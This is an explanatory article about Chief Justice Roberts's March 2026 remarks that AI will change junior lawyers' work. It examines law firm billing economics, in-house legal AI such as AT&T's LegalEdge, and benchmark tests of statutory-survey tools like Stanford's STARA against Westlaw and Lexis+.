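# Chief Justice Roberts's 2026 warning that AI will make things tough for young lawyers

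## What did Chief Justice Roberts say about AI and young lawyers?

On March 17, 2026, in a public conversation at Rice University in Houston, Chief Justice John G. Roberts Jr. said that artificial intelligence (AI) would change legal work, and that people considering law school "have to realize that it's going to be a different job." The quotation comes from *Inside the court*, an account of the event on the university's news site. Two weaker sources also credit him with a blunter warning that AI now does in minutes the reviews of statutes that used to take junior associates days, and that this will be "really tough for young lawyers."

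When lawyers talk about asking AI a legal question, they usually mean asking a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text how to answer questions and draft documents. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made such systems widely known, and some lawyers were using them for research within months.

### The work in question

A large American law firm has two main ranks. Partners are senior lawyers who run the firm's work and usually share in its profits. Associates are salaried lawyers who don't own any of the firm, and a junior associate is in roughly the first three years of practice. Firms commonly charge by the billable hour, which is an hour of a lawyer's time billed to the client at a set rate. If a research task takes an associate three days, the firm may bill the client for three days of work.

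Much of that research concerns statutes, the laws that legislatures pass. One common assignment is the statutory survey, a search for every law on one question, often across all fifty states, to compare the results. For example, a retailer with shops in every state might want to know how soon it must pay a worker it has just dismissed. An associate doing the survey by hand finds the section on final wages in each state's code, reads the related definitions and exceptions, checks whether the legislature has amended the section, and enters the deadline and citation in a table. Most of these steps are simple, but the associate has to repeat them fifty times, and one overlooked exception can make a row of the table wrong.

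A language model can attempt the same survey from what it learned in training, which may be out of date. It can also use retrieval, in which software searches a set of documents, such as the current state codes, and the model answers from the passages the search finds. With either method, the model may produce a fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist.

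Judges also have junior help from law clerks, lawyers who research and draft for them. Clerks are usually recent graduates, and they often stay for a year or two before joining a firm. Roberts began his career as a clerk, first for Judge Henry Friendly on the federal appeals court in New York and then for William Rehnquist at the Supreme Court. He later worked in private practice, where he often argued cases before the Supreme Court, which he now leads.

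### The conversation at Rice

The event took place at Rice University's Baker Institute for Public Policy, a nonpartisan research organization. The university's announcement listed it for 11 a.m. to noon in Stude Concert Hall, with a livestream. Lee Rosenthal, a senior judge of the federal trial court for the Southern District of Texas and a former Rice trustee, asked the questions.

Roberts rarely speaks in public outside the court, and Rosenthal asked him why he had returned to Rice 13 years after his first visit. He credited James A. Baker III, the institute's honorary chair and his boss in the Reagan White House about 45 years earlier. Elliott (2026) reported in *Chief Justice Deflects Criticism of SCOTUS at Texas Appearance* that Baker ended his invitation letter by saying he looked forward to a "favorable response," and that Roberts joked he was still used to saying yes to Baker.

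The conversation covered Roberts's confirmation in 2005, the portraits of earlier chief justices, public misunderstandings of the court, and technology. Roberts recalled seeing his first word processor in 1980, when he was a law clerk, and said that technological change had sped up dramatically since then. He then gave his advice to prospective law students about "a different job" and described how research would go: "Well, go research this and give me this answer. Just ask AI." He added that "AI will make mistakes, but so do young lawyers," and concluded that "work will change."

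It is unclear who is speaking in that sketch. "Go research this and give me this answer" sounds like a partner's order to an associate, so Roberts may have been picturing a partner who now gives the question to a language model instead. But he was addressing future law students, and he introduced the order with "You're going to say," which suggests that the new lawyer is the one instructing the AI. The phrase "a different job" fits both readings, but the difference matters to anyone entering the profession, because a new lawyer loses an assignment under the first and gains an assistant under the second.

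By comparing AI's mistakes with those of young lawyers, Roberts suggested that AI could be useful for research without being perfect, provided it did about as well as the people who do the work now. Partners do not expect a junior associate's research to be free of errors, and a careful partner checks it before relying on it. Roberts did not estimate how often AI or young lawyers make mistakes, or say whether AI's errors would be as easy for a supervisor to catch.

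The blunter warning would settle who loses the assignment, because it describes work moving away from junior associates and treats the result as a hardship. But it is less well attested. The comparison of minutes with days and the phrase "really tough for young lawyers" appear in a machine-written summary and on a career coach's blog, and neither Rice University nor Elliott included them in reporting the conversation. They are consistent with the remarks Rice did quote, and Roberts may well have said them, but the exact words are less reliable than "a different job." Whoever phrased it, the claim can still be tested by checking whether AI can do a statutory survey in minutes and whether hiring of new lawyers falls.

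In both versions, Roberts was making a forecast based on experience and judgment. The quoted passages on AI contain no hiring figures or studies and name no product. He did use figures that day to rebut the idea that his court overturns precedent unusually often. *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reports that he gave rates of about 3.2 percent of cases under Earl Warren, 3.4 percent under Warren Burger, a little over 2 percent under Rehnquist and roughly 1.2 percent under himself.

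That experience is considerable, though some of it is old. Roberts did research for more senior lawyers early in his career, and he has worked with law clerks since becoming a judge. But he left private practice in 2003 to join the federal appeals court in Washington, almost two decades before ChatGPT was released. He has never had to staff a case at a law firm, or justify an associate's hours to a client, when a language model could have done part of the research. His view of what AI can do for legal research may be well informed, but he is an outside observer of how firms will respond.

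Roberts also described how technology had changed the Supreme Court's work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the justices had to hear arguments remotely, sometimes with all nine of them and several advocates on one screen. Because this format was cumbersome, the court replaced its usual free-for-all with a more orderly procedure. It kept some of that procedure afterward, which gives the justices more time for questions. Roberts said arguments that used to last an hour now often run to about two, and he thought the court needed a better limit.

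Roberts had something to say about judges and AI too, namely that they would need courage to disagree with it.

### Why the remarks drew little notice

Few people who read news reports of the event would have learned that AI came up. Rice University's *Dateline Rice for March 18, 2026* (2026), a daily list of press mentions, collected 17 headlines about the visit from 16 outlets. Sixteen concerned attacks on judges or the Supreme Court. The exception was the *Houston Business Journal*, which based its headline on the "different job" quotation. Bashman (2026), whose blog *How Appealing* rounds up legal news, listed further reports from the *Houston Chronicle*, Bloomberg News and Courthouse News Service, and these also led with the attacks.

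The timing explains why editors focused on his remarks about hostility toward judges. In February the court had struck down President Donald Trump's global tariffs by six votes to three, in an opinion that Roberts wrote, and Trump had attacked the justices in the majority in response. Roberts's comments at Rice were his first in public since those attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roberts Slams ‘Dangerous’ Attacks on Supreme Court Justices* (2026). A day and a half before the event, Trump had called the court "little more than a weaponized and unjust Political Organization" in a social media post, according to Collins in *The inscrutable Chief Justice John Roberts*. When Rosenthal asked about threats against judges, Roberts replied that "personally directed hostility is dangerous and it's got to stop." He did not name Trump, and he said that the hostility did not come from any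 one political side.

Readers looking for the rest of the conversation could easily miss what Roberts said about lawyers. A Volokh Conspiracy post collecting his other remarks of interest quoted several at length, including one about his fondness for the Smithsonian's pandas, but mentioned AI only once, in connection with judges. As a result, a dozen news reports carry the rebuke in nearly identical wording, while his remarks about young lawyers appear in only a handful of accounts. The Baker Institute did post a video of the whole conversation on YouTube the same day.

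### His earlier statements on AI

Roberts issues a report on the federal judiciary every December 31, and he had already devoted most of the 2023 report to AI, which he called the "latest technological frontier." Associated Press (2024) said the report discussed both the promise and the shortcomings of the technology.

His best-known prediction in that report was that human judges "will be around for a while" but that AI would significantly affect judicial work, especially in the trial courts. Roberts also promised that committees of the federal judiciary would consider how litigants and courts should use AI, according to Howe in *AI won’t displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*.

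SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, highlighted the report's suggestion that legal research without AI might soon be hard to imagine. Roberts expected AI to make key information far easier to get, both for lawyers and for people without one, but he also warned of the risk of "invading privacy interests and dehumanizing the law." He wrote that law professors were telling him "with both awe and angst" that AI could apparently earn B grades on law school assignments and pass the bar exam, the licensing test that law graduates take before they can practice. By the end of 2023, he was already comparing AI with people starting legal careers, although he drew no conclusion about their jobs.

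Roberts's report came out days after fake citations generated by AI turned up in the court records of a case involving Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer. In it, Roberts discussed language models' tendency to invent material, known as hallucination, and remarked drily that citing non-existent cases is "always a bad idea." When he said at Rice that AI "will make mistakes," he had known for more than two years how embarrassing those mistakes could be, and he still thought the work would change.

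Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is skeptical of AI in classrooms, was surprised that Roberts had not considered how AI would affect legal education in the 2023 report. He argued that courts depend on lawyers, so if AI harms the way lawyers learn, it will eventually harm the courts. The criticism is fair, because the report treats AI mainly as a tool that courts and lawyers will adopt, and discusses much less how people will become good lawyers once AI is in use.

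Roberts came closer to that question in May 2025, in a talk at Georgetown University's law school. Georgetown Law reported that he discussed the challenges facing young lawyers and the skills they need to bring AI into legal practice. He thought both had changed significantly since he started out, according to the school. This is a paraphrase, so little can be inferred from the exact wording, but it presents AI as something for young lawyers to master.

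At Rice ten months later, Roberts went further. He told prospective students that AI would change the job itself, not just require lawyers to learn a new skill. His example was research, the task that he and most other lawyers of his generation had started out on.

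## Why would faster legal research hurt junior lawyers?

The blunter warning attributed to Roberts doesn't explain why faster research would make things tough for young lawyers. A faster tool often makes a worker more valuable, so an associate who can finish a three-day task in a morning might expect to do well. Whether that happens depends on how law firms make money from associates and on what clients do when legal work gets cheaper.

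### How firms make money from associates

Suppose an associate bills 1,900 hours a year at $500 an hour, so clients pay $950,000. If the associate's salary, office and support cost the firm $475,000, the partners keep the other $475,000. A partner with four such associates gains $1.9 million a year on top of the fees from the partner's own hours.

Lawyers call the number of associates whose hours a firm sells for each partner its leverage. Citi, a bank that surveys law firms' finances, uses a broader measure in slides posted online by the College of Law Practice Management: the number of lawyers without an ownership stake for each partner who has one. By either measure, more leverage means more profit per partner, provided the firm can sell the hours.

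In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *From up or out to up and out*, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe law firms as pyramids whose base subsidizes the top. Many juniors do high-volume work, and the revenue from it supports a smaller number of partners whose work calls for more judgment.

Firms give routine research to juniors because their time is cheaper. A partner who charges $1,200 an hour might finish a fifty-state survey in 16 hours when an associate would need 24, but the client would pay $19,200 instead of $12,000, and the partner would lose two days that could have gone to negotiating or arguing a case. Economists describe many organizations as dividing work this way, with less experienced people handling the ordinary problems and passing the unusual ones up. A statutory survey suits that arrangement because most of the fifty states are straightforward,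 and the associate can take the two or three puzzling ones to the partner.

Engelland (2026), in *Move over, “Death of the billable hour”*, wrote that document review, due diligence and first-pass research bring in revenue and also, at least in theory, train the next generation of partners. Engelland works for the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, and reported from Legalweek, a legal technology conference held in New York the week before Roberts spoke at Rice. Barclay Blair, who runs AI innovation at the firm DLA Piper, said there that due diligence on some financial contracts (checking them for problems before a deal) already took two hours instead of 15 to 20.

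### What happens to the hours

In a hypothetical example, an associate takes 24 hours to survey the fifty states' laws on final wages by hand, and the client pays $12,000 at $500 an hour. With AI, the same survey takes 6.5 hours. The associate spends half an hour framing the question and running the search, then six hours checking the results at about seven minutes per state. The client pays $3,250.

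The firm has sold 17.5 fewer hours, a drop of 73 percent. To keep its associates equally busy, it needs to sell 24 ÷ 6.5, or about 3.7, surveys for every one it used to sell. Because the hourly rate hasn't changed, the price has fallen in proportion to the hours, so clients would have to keep spending $12,000 in total. This requires a price elasticity of demand of at least one, meaning that when the price falls, clients buy enough extra that their total spending doesn't fall.

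Almost all of the remaining time is spent checking the AI's output, so the result depends heavily on how far a lawyer can trust it. If 90 minutes of checking were enough, the survey would take two hours, and demand would have to rise twelvefold to keep the associate's hours the same. If checking each row took as long as finding the statute by hand, AI would save no time and the associate's hours wouldn't fall.

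A survey is also only a small part of a junior associate's year. Suppose a fifth of the associate's 1,900 hours goes to tasks that shrink by 73 percent. The same work would then take about 277 fewer hours per associate, or 15 percent of the total, and a firm with 100 junior associates could do it with about 85. That would be a serious loss for the people who missed out on those jobs, but the 15 percent drop in jobs would be much smaller than the 73 percent drop in time spent on the survey.

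Firms could try to make up the money by raising their rates. To earn $12,000 from 6.5 hours, the firm would have to charge about $1,850 an hour. *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026* (Engelland, 2026) reports that rates rose by an average of more than 7 percent in 2025. At 7 percent a year, going from $500 to $1,850 would take about 19 years.

A fixed fee changes the result much more for the firm than for the associate. In the table below, an hour of the associate's time costs the firm $250, as in the earlier example. The table excludes the cost of the AI software.

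| Arrangement | Client pays | Associate's time costs | Firm keeps | Associate hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, billed hourly | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 24 |
| With AI, billed hourly | $3,250 | $1,625 | $1,625 | 6.5 |
| With AI, fixed fee of $12,000 | $12,000 | $1,625 | $10,375 | 6.5 |
| With AI, fixed fee of $8,000 | $8,000 | $1,625 | $6,375 | 6.5 |

Under hourly billing, the firm loses most of its profit on the survey when it uses AI, which gives it a reason to go slowly. Under a fixed fee, it profits from every hour it saves, and it can cut the client's price by a third and still make more profit than it did before AI. The associate works 6.5 hours under each of these arrangements, so a fixed fee protects the partners' income while removing their reason to keep the associate busy.

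The savings in the table are also partly theoretical. An associate's salary is the same whether the survey takes 24 hours or 6.5, so the firm gains financially only if it finds the associate other billable work or employs fewer associates. Faster research can therefore lead partners to hire fewer junior lawyers, even if they don't believe AI can replace one, because they see that the juniors they already have are short of work.

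Fixed fees are still far from universal. Matthew Kohel, a partner at Saul Ewing, told the Legalweek audience that his firm wasn't seeing meaningful pressure from clients to move away from hourly billing, Engelland reported. But in a late 2025 survey by Citi and the consultancy Hildebrandt, 35 percent of firms expected to change their billable hour models within two years, according to Law360 Pulse's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says* (2025).

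### Clients ask for the savings

At Legalweek, Ellen Hudock of the drug company GSK said that clients now ask law firms what AI they use, how they use it and how it generates savings. The firms often answered that they were still gathering the data. Some clients have begun asking for invoices that show, line by line, whether AI did a task and how much time it saved. Others have told firms that they won't pay for certain services at all if AI performs them, according to Blair. Engelland didn't name the clients or the services.

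Such a rule bars payment for AI's work but not for junior lawyers' time, so in principle a firm could give the task back to an associate. But a client who knows that a machine can do the job in minutes is unlikely to keep paying for three days of an associate's time. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have asked their outside lawyers why faster work hasn't lowered their bills, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). In June, Ford's general counsel, its top in-house lawyer, warned law firms that Ford's own progress with AI would raise its expectations of them, in an open letter published as Bloomberg Law's *Ford Motor GC to Law Firms* (2026).

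AT&T has gone furthest of the companies whose plans are public. In January 2026 it launched LegalEdge, an in-house unit that does legal work with AI. By May, LegalEdge had taken on nearly all of the company's legal research and e-discovery (sorting electronic documents for lawsuits), according to eDiscovery Today's *LegalEdge Gives This Corporate Legal* (2026). On some matters it was doing 20 to 25 percent of the work, almost all of which AT&T had previously sent to law firms and technology companies. The unit handled nearly 100 matters in its first six months (EconoTimes, *AT&T LegalEdge Handles Nearly 100 Matters in Its First Six Months*, 2026).

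AT&T also plans to cut its list of national law firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20, according to a trade press article, LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). A shorter list doesn't by itself mean less work for law firms, since the remaining firms may each get more. The same article put the work that AT&T had moved to LegalEdge at "thousands of hours," which could be the work of only a few people, since an associate bills close to two thousand hours a year. AT&T's case is important because the first work it took back was legal research, the task Roberts used as his example.

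Surveys don't yet show companies following AT&T in large numbers. In a survey of 135 corporate law departments reported by the legal news site Above the Law (2025), 37 percent expected to spend more on outside lawyers, down from 58 percent the year before. But Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026) reported in February that 47 percent of companies' top lawyers were relying on outside providers to handle increases in work and risk, up from 32 percent. Both results could be right, because the surveys asked different questions and "outside providers" can include businesses other than law firms.

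### When does a company keep the work in-house?

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, November 2026) examines whether AI is moving legal work away from law firms. It compares an economic model of who does legal work with data on American courts, lawyers and firms.

Their model of a company's choice is simple. Doing a category of work in-house has a fixed yearly cost, F, for people, oversight and coordination, plus a cost per task, c. Buying the work from outside costs p per task. Provided p is higher than c, the company should bring the work in-house once it needs at least q* tasks a year, where

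q* = F / (p − c)

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an in-house team would cost a retailer $160,000 a year plus $4,000 per survey, while a law firm charges $12,000 per survey. The team would save $8,000 on each survey, so the threshold is 160,000 ÷ 8,000, or 20 surveys a year. If AI lowers the in-house cost to $1,000 per survey and the firm's price doesn't change, the threshold falls to about 15, and more companies will do the work themselves. But if the law firm uses AI too and charges $3,250, the threshold rises to about 71. Few retailers need that many surveys, so most would keep hiring a firm.

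AI can therefore push work in either direction, depending on whether law firms pass on their savings. If a firm keeps charging $12,000 while its costs fall sharply, it earns a bigger profit on each survey but gives its clients a stronger reason to do what AT&T has done. Cutting the price may keep the client, but the firm will sell far fewer associate hours.

Companies can also move work from an expensive firm to a cheaper one. In the model, clients forbid AI on some matters and allow it on others, and Zhang and colleagues assume that clients are more sensitive to price on the matters where they allow it. When AI makes cheaper firms better, the price-sensitive matters move to them. The expensive firm's remaining clients care less about price, so its most profitable price rises even though it has less work.

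The size of the effect depends on the mix of work. If the expensive firm hasn't adopted AI, its most profitable markup over cost is one divided by the average price sensitivity of the work it still sells. Suppose half of its work is twice as price-sensitive as the rest. If it lost that half, its most profitable markup would rise by 50 percent. A firm in this position could have a very good year while needing fewer junior associates, so strong profits at large firms are poor evidence that juniors are safe.

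The 2025 figures largely fit this pattern. Revenue at the 100 highest-grossing American firms grew 13 percent, while billable hours grew only 0.1 percent at the 50 of those firms in a Thomson Reuters sample. Hourly rates at the top firms rose about 9 percent. Hours at midsize firms, which charge less, grew roughly 5 percent in the second half of the year. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and around $600 elsewhere, so a client could save a lot by moving a routine matter to a cheaper firm.

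There was much less evidence that companies were hiring lawyers to do the work themselves. Using census survey data from 42 states, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of lawyers employed in the private sector who worked outside law firms rose from 22.8 percent in 2010 to 28.7 percent in 2019, before language models mattered, but only to 29 percent by 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not add in-house lawyers faster.

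Hours did not fall faster after 2022 in the specialties where AI performs best. In patent and tax work, where AI does relatively well, hours were already falling before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that something else caused the decline.

The clearest change was among people who go to court without a lawyer. In federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with at least one self-represented party had stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades, but reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. To separate AI's possible influence from other changes in the courts, the economists compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. They estimated a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The increase was particularly large in cases where the person suing has to write a complaint from scratch, such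 as civil rights cases. Few of these people would have hired a large firm, so the finding has little direct bearing on associates at large firms.

The study counts lawyers without separating juniors from seniors, which is its main limitation as evidence on Roberts's warning. A firm could replace ten first-year associates with ten experienced ones, and the employment figures would look the same. Those figures also end in 2024, before AT&T launched LegalEdge. Even later figures would miss much of what AT&T did, because an in-house team with AI can take on more work without growing. The revenue and hours figures come from different samples of firms. The economists say that they can't tell how much of the shift between firms AI caused, and that companies were already moving work to cheaper firms before it arrived.

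All three work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, and they cite three of its tests to explain why companies haven't brought more work in-house. The findings on courts, employment and revenue don't depend on those tests.

### The case for fewer associates

Danny David, the managing partner of Baker Botts, said that firms which make their money from large numbers of associates are in more danger when AI cuts the time a case or deal takes (Zaretsky, *This Biglaw Leader Thinks AI May Trigger Layoffs*). He thought some firms might well lay off lawyers as a result. He said his own firm wouldn't, because its clients pay for judgment on hard problems.

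David's reasoning about leverage holds up, even though he had an obvious interest in saying that his competitors were in more danger than he was. A firm that profits from selling many hours of routine work loses money when that work shrinks, and it has little reason to replace the associates who leave. But he also called AI the best thing ever to happen to the next generation's careers.

Economic theory offers some support for this. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models firms whose workers use generative AI and whose managers may check the results. As AI makes workers more productive, firms in the model tend to employ fewer but more knowledgeable people, and each manager gradually oversees more of them. A law firm that followed this pattern would have fewer associates and require more knowledge from new hires, but it wouldn't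 necessarily have fewer associates per partner, because it would need fewer partners too. The result follows from the model's assumptions about profit-seeking firms and doesn't draw on data from law firms.

A few firms are trying to do without junior lawyers altogether. Pierson Ferdinand, which launched in January 2024, has no associates and relies on AI products such as Harvey for labor-intensive work. It has reached 300 partners, according to Artificial Lawyer's *‘Zero Associates’ Firm Pierson Ferdinand Hits 300 Partners* (2026). In August, a trial lawyer left Quinn Emanuel after 17 years to start a firm that LawFuel's *Quinn Emanuel’s “AI evangelist” quits to build the anti-pyramid law firm* (2026) described as the opposite of the usual structure. Pierson Ferdinand's growth shows that experienced lawyers can sell their services without also selling juniors' hours. But the whole profession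 may not be able to work this way, because a firm that has never employed associates has to recruit partners who learned the job elsewhere.

### Why the hours might come back

The most optimistic reply is that demand for legal work will grow as it gets cheaper. Wingens, of the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, made this argument in June 2026 in *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work*. He compared legal services with coal in the 1860s, when the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased demand for coal by making it worthwhile to burn in many more places. This is now called the Jevons paradox.

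Wingens said a client of his firm dropped a large project a few years ago because of its price. The firm later used AI to cut the expected cost by about 70 percent, even though its hourly rates had risen, and the work went ahead. He expects the same to happen with lawsuits that are too expensive to pursue today, and he thinks clients who use AI to make more deals and inventions will need more lawyers to handle them.

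The revived project is good evidence that cheaper work can create new demand, because the firm would not otherwise have sold any of the hours spent on it. It is weaker evidence about the firm's total revenue or hours. At a 70 percent lower price, a firm has to sell more than three projects to bring in what one would have earned before, so for every client who would have paid the old price, it needs several who wouldn't have. If rates have gone up, hours fall even further than revenue.

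Demand for surveys could grow. A retailer that used to commission one every three years might now want an update every quarter, and a chain with shops in six states might order its first. But many legal questions need answering only once, and a company won't dismiss more employees just because it has become cheaper to look up when to pay them. Across all their work, large firms' hours grew by 1.9 percent in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. So either AI had not yet saved many hours by then, or new work had made up for the hours it did save. That growth is not evidence of a boom on the scale of the one Jevons described in coal.

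The rise in self-representation may indirectly help junior lawyers, because someone who files a lawsuit with AI's help usually has an opponent, and an opponent that is a company will probably hire a lawyer. Between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, self-represented cases in the study's main districts grew by 86 percent and represented cases by 21 percent. Part of the growth in represented cases was a recovery, since they were still 3 percent below their 2019 level in 2025.

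Even Wingens acknowledged that AI will take some work away from juniors. On smaller matters, he wrote, senior lawyers can sometimes do junior-level tasks themselves. He also expected companies to bring more routine work in-house. His case for hiring more juniors depends on demand growing faster than AI can handle it, and on juniors being able to do work that used to need someone more senior.

That second condition is close to an argument that Raffi Melkonian (2026), a practicing lawyer, made in *AI and the Future of Junior Lawyers* on January 1, about ten weeks before Roberts's visit to Rice. Melkonian was answering a politician who had repeated a law firm partner's claim that AI could produce in an hour a motion that might take an associate a week. The politician advised people considering law school to beware. Melkonian called this "overwrought."

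His first reason was that AI was not reliably producing work that a firm could file in court, except for the most routine motions. Even a federal judge had recently had to explain to Congress an order full of errors that apparently came from AI. His second reason was that the profession had been through this before. When he started out, associates spent long nights at financial printers, seeing companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission through to publication, and firms billed enormous amounts for it. Technology made that work unnecessary, and associates moved on to more substantial tasks.

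This is a good answer to the claim that junior lawyers are about to become obsolete, but a weaker one to the claim that firms will need fewer of them. When the nights at the printer ended, associates still had research and document review to fill their time, and AI can now speed up both. Melkonian himself named sorting millions of documents as one of AI's most promising uses. He thought AI could not decide what is worth fighting over in a case, which he said takes experience. Junior associates have less experience than any other lawyers at the firm, so his argument applies better to partners than to the people he was trying to reassure.

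His description of AI's abilities is also out of date because legal AI improved quickly during 2026, though it still fails to complete most of the hardest multi-step tasks.

A firm can also keep its juniors and cover the lost billable hours itself. Ropes & Gray lets first-year associates spend about 20 percent of their annual target, roughly 400 hours, on learning and experimenting with AI. The hours count toward the target, and clients don't pay for them, LawFuel reported. The 400 hours exceed the 277 that AI removed from the associate's year in the illustrative example. At $500 an hour, the firm would be giving up $200,000 in potential billing per associate. A rich firm can afford this for as long as its partners regard it as an investment, but a firm with thinner margins may not be able to.

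The best reason for partners to make that investment is that they will eventually retire. "These partners don't just come out of the ether," Lorie Almon, who chairs the firm Seyfarth, said in Seyfarth's *Law.com Quotes Lorie Almon on AI’s Emerging Impact on Associate Hiring* (2026). "We will always keep hiring junior attorneys." Large firms are therefore very unlikely to stop hiring new lawyers. But under "up or out," most associates never become partners, so a firm that hires juniors only to replace its partners needs far fewer of them than one that depends on income from their billable hours.

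A firm can also let others train its future senior lawyers and then hire them. The late 2025 survey by Citi and Hildebrandt suggests that many large firms are moving toward this approach. While 86 percent planned to have more associates by the end of 2027, only 35 percent planned to hire larger first-year classes, according to Law360 Pulse. The report concluded that firms would shift toward more senior associates, probably because of AI. A quarter of firms expected their leverage to change by 2027, and 63 percent expected it to change by 2035. A year earlier, 91 percent had expected no change by 2026.

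Firms often revise plans and expectations like these, but if they hold, Roberts's warning could come true without any firm shrinking. The number of associates could keep rising while new graduates found it harder to get hired as associates, at least until firms ran out of experienced associates to hire from each other.

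## Can AI review statutes in minutes?

AI can now produce a fifty-state survey in minutes, but in a test published in March 2026, two widely used commercial tools got more than a third of the questions wrong. A research system from Stanford University was about as accurate as a team of government attorneys who had spent six months on the work, but it takes closer to an hour per question. Accuracy matters to junior associates because a firm can save their hours only if it trusts the tool.

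### Why statutory surveys are hard

One problem is the amount of text. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, collected the statutes of all fifty states and counted 488 million words in 1.8 million sections. Regulations, which often hold the details, added 268 million words from the 45 states whose rules they could obtain.

A computer can search that much text easily, but it has more trouble with the way legislatures write. Many provisions are fragments that make sense only alongside text elsewhere. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, gives the example of an item in a federal list about cost savings from transferring agencies to "the Corporation." The item belongs to a sentence that begins further up, with an order that the president send Congress a reorganization plan within 120 days. Another section of the same chapter defines the Corporation as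 the US International Development Finance Corporation. A reader who sees only the fragment can't tell that it is part of a duty to report to Congress.

Exceptions and dates can also mislead. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Utah law on benefit overpayments. Recipients have to repay the money regardless of fault, but another subsection stops the state from recovering its attorney fees if its own error caused the overpayment, which can look like forgiveness of the debt. Vermont's code still contains a wage test for extended unemployment benefits that stopped applying to new claims in 1993.

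States also use different words for the same thing. Unemployment insurance falls under the "Employment Security Act" in Kansas and is called "Reemployment Assistance" in Florida, so a keyword search that works in one state can miss the law in another.

The hardest finding to establish in a survey of state laws is often that a state has no law on a question, because the researcher has to be confident that nothing anywhere in its code qualifies. People have struggled with such exhaustive searches for decades. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had students search the federal code for provisions that discriminated by sex. They used 59 keywords, and the final report called its list "extensive, but not exhaustive," according to Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025). In 1982 the Justice Department set out to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers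 had only a rough guess of 3,000.

Hariri and Ho cite an estimate that a thorough survey by hand takes about three months. The "days" in the warning attributed to Roberts are therefore more plausible for a narrow question, such as when a dismissed worker must be paid, than for a broad one.

### How Stanford's system works

Stanford's RegLab, a research group that works with government agencies, built the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, to deal with these problems. STARA processes a legal code before users ask questions.

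First, the software splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records each one's place in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then joins short neighboring units and divides very long ones, aiming for pieces of about 1,000 words. The researchers found that a language model often lacked context with fewer than 100 words and became unreliable with more than 2,000.

Next, STARA adds to each piece the text that a careful lawyer would look up: its headings, the definitions that apply to it, the opening words of any sentence that began higher up, and any later text that changes its meaning. For example, one section of San Francisco's administrative code defines terms for all of Chapter 41, so STARA adds those definitions wherever the chapter uses the terms.

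The user then describes what to look for, if possible with examples, and a language model expands the description into detailed criteria. An optional keyword filter reduces the code to a shortlist, typically of several thousand pieces. The filter saves computing time, but it can discard a relevant law that uses unusual wording before the model reads it.

Finally, a language model reads every piece on the shortlist, decides whether it meets the criteria, and gives its reasons and a citation. Ordinary retrieval gives the model only a few promising passages (five in Hariri and Ho's experiments). That is often enough to answer a question about one law, but a survey has to find every law that qualifies.

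Two measures of how well such a search worked are precision, the share of reported items that are right, and recall, the share of right items that the system reported. A tool can get perfect recall but poor precision by listing everything, or perfect precision but poor recall by listing only one obvious law.

Surani and colleagues used these measures to test which parts of STARA mattered. They had it look for federal crimes, first giving the model only the bare text of each piece. Recall was 99 percent, but precision was 58 percent because the model also flagged provisions that resembled crimes but weren't. Better instructions raised precision to 76 percent. Adding the missing beginnings and ends of sentences raised it to 96 percent, and the full system reached 98 percent.

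The full system was worse at reporting what the laws said than at finding them. It gave the offense, its severity and the penalty completely and correctly in 76 percent of a sample of 50. A client who needs to know what each state's deadline is, not just whether it has one, depends on accurate reporting.

STARA found 1,983 federal criminal provisions, 514 of them missing from the best previous list. Google's Gemini Deep Research, a general research tool, found 282. Westlaw's AI survey tool did worse and listed 121 provisions that do not exist. But few clients want a list of every federal crime, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the commercial tools handle an ordinary survey.

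### A survey with an answer key

A fifty-state survey is hard to grade because somebody has to know the right answers. For unemployment insurance, the answers are available because attorneys at the US Department of Labor regularly update a 200-page comparison of the states' laws, which takes a team of them about six months. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into a test called LaborBench. One question is whether a person receiving benefits in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld.

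They tried five language models on the yes-or-no questions, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were small, inexpensive models even then. With retrieval, the models averaged 66 percent accuracy. Some mistakes were basic. The Colorado and federal definitions of an employer both refer to employing someone on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini correctly gave the Colorado threshold as 20 days but gave the federal one as 20 weeks, so it reported a difference that didn't exist.

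Afane and colleagues then tested STARA and the survey tools in Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions, made up of 40 types of question repeated across the states. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and LexisNexis owns Lexis+, and lawyers use both for research.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models with retrieval (Hariri and Ho's average) | 66% | 57% | 81% |
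| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

In a fifty-row table, 58 percent accuracy means 21 wrong rows, and 92 percent means four. Westlaw's 58 percent is about what a person would have scored by answering "no" every time, because the figures imply that about 42 percent of the answers in the original key were "yes."

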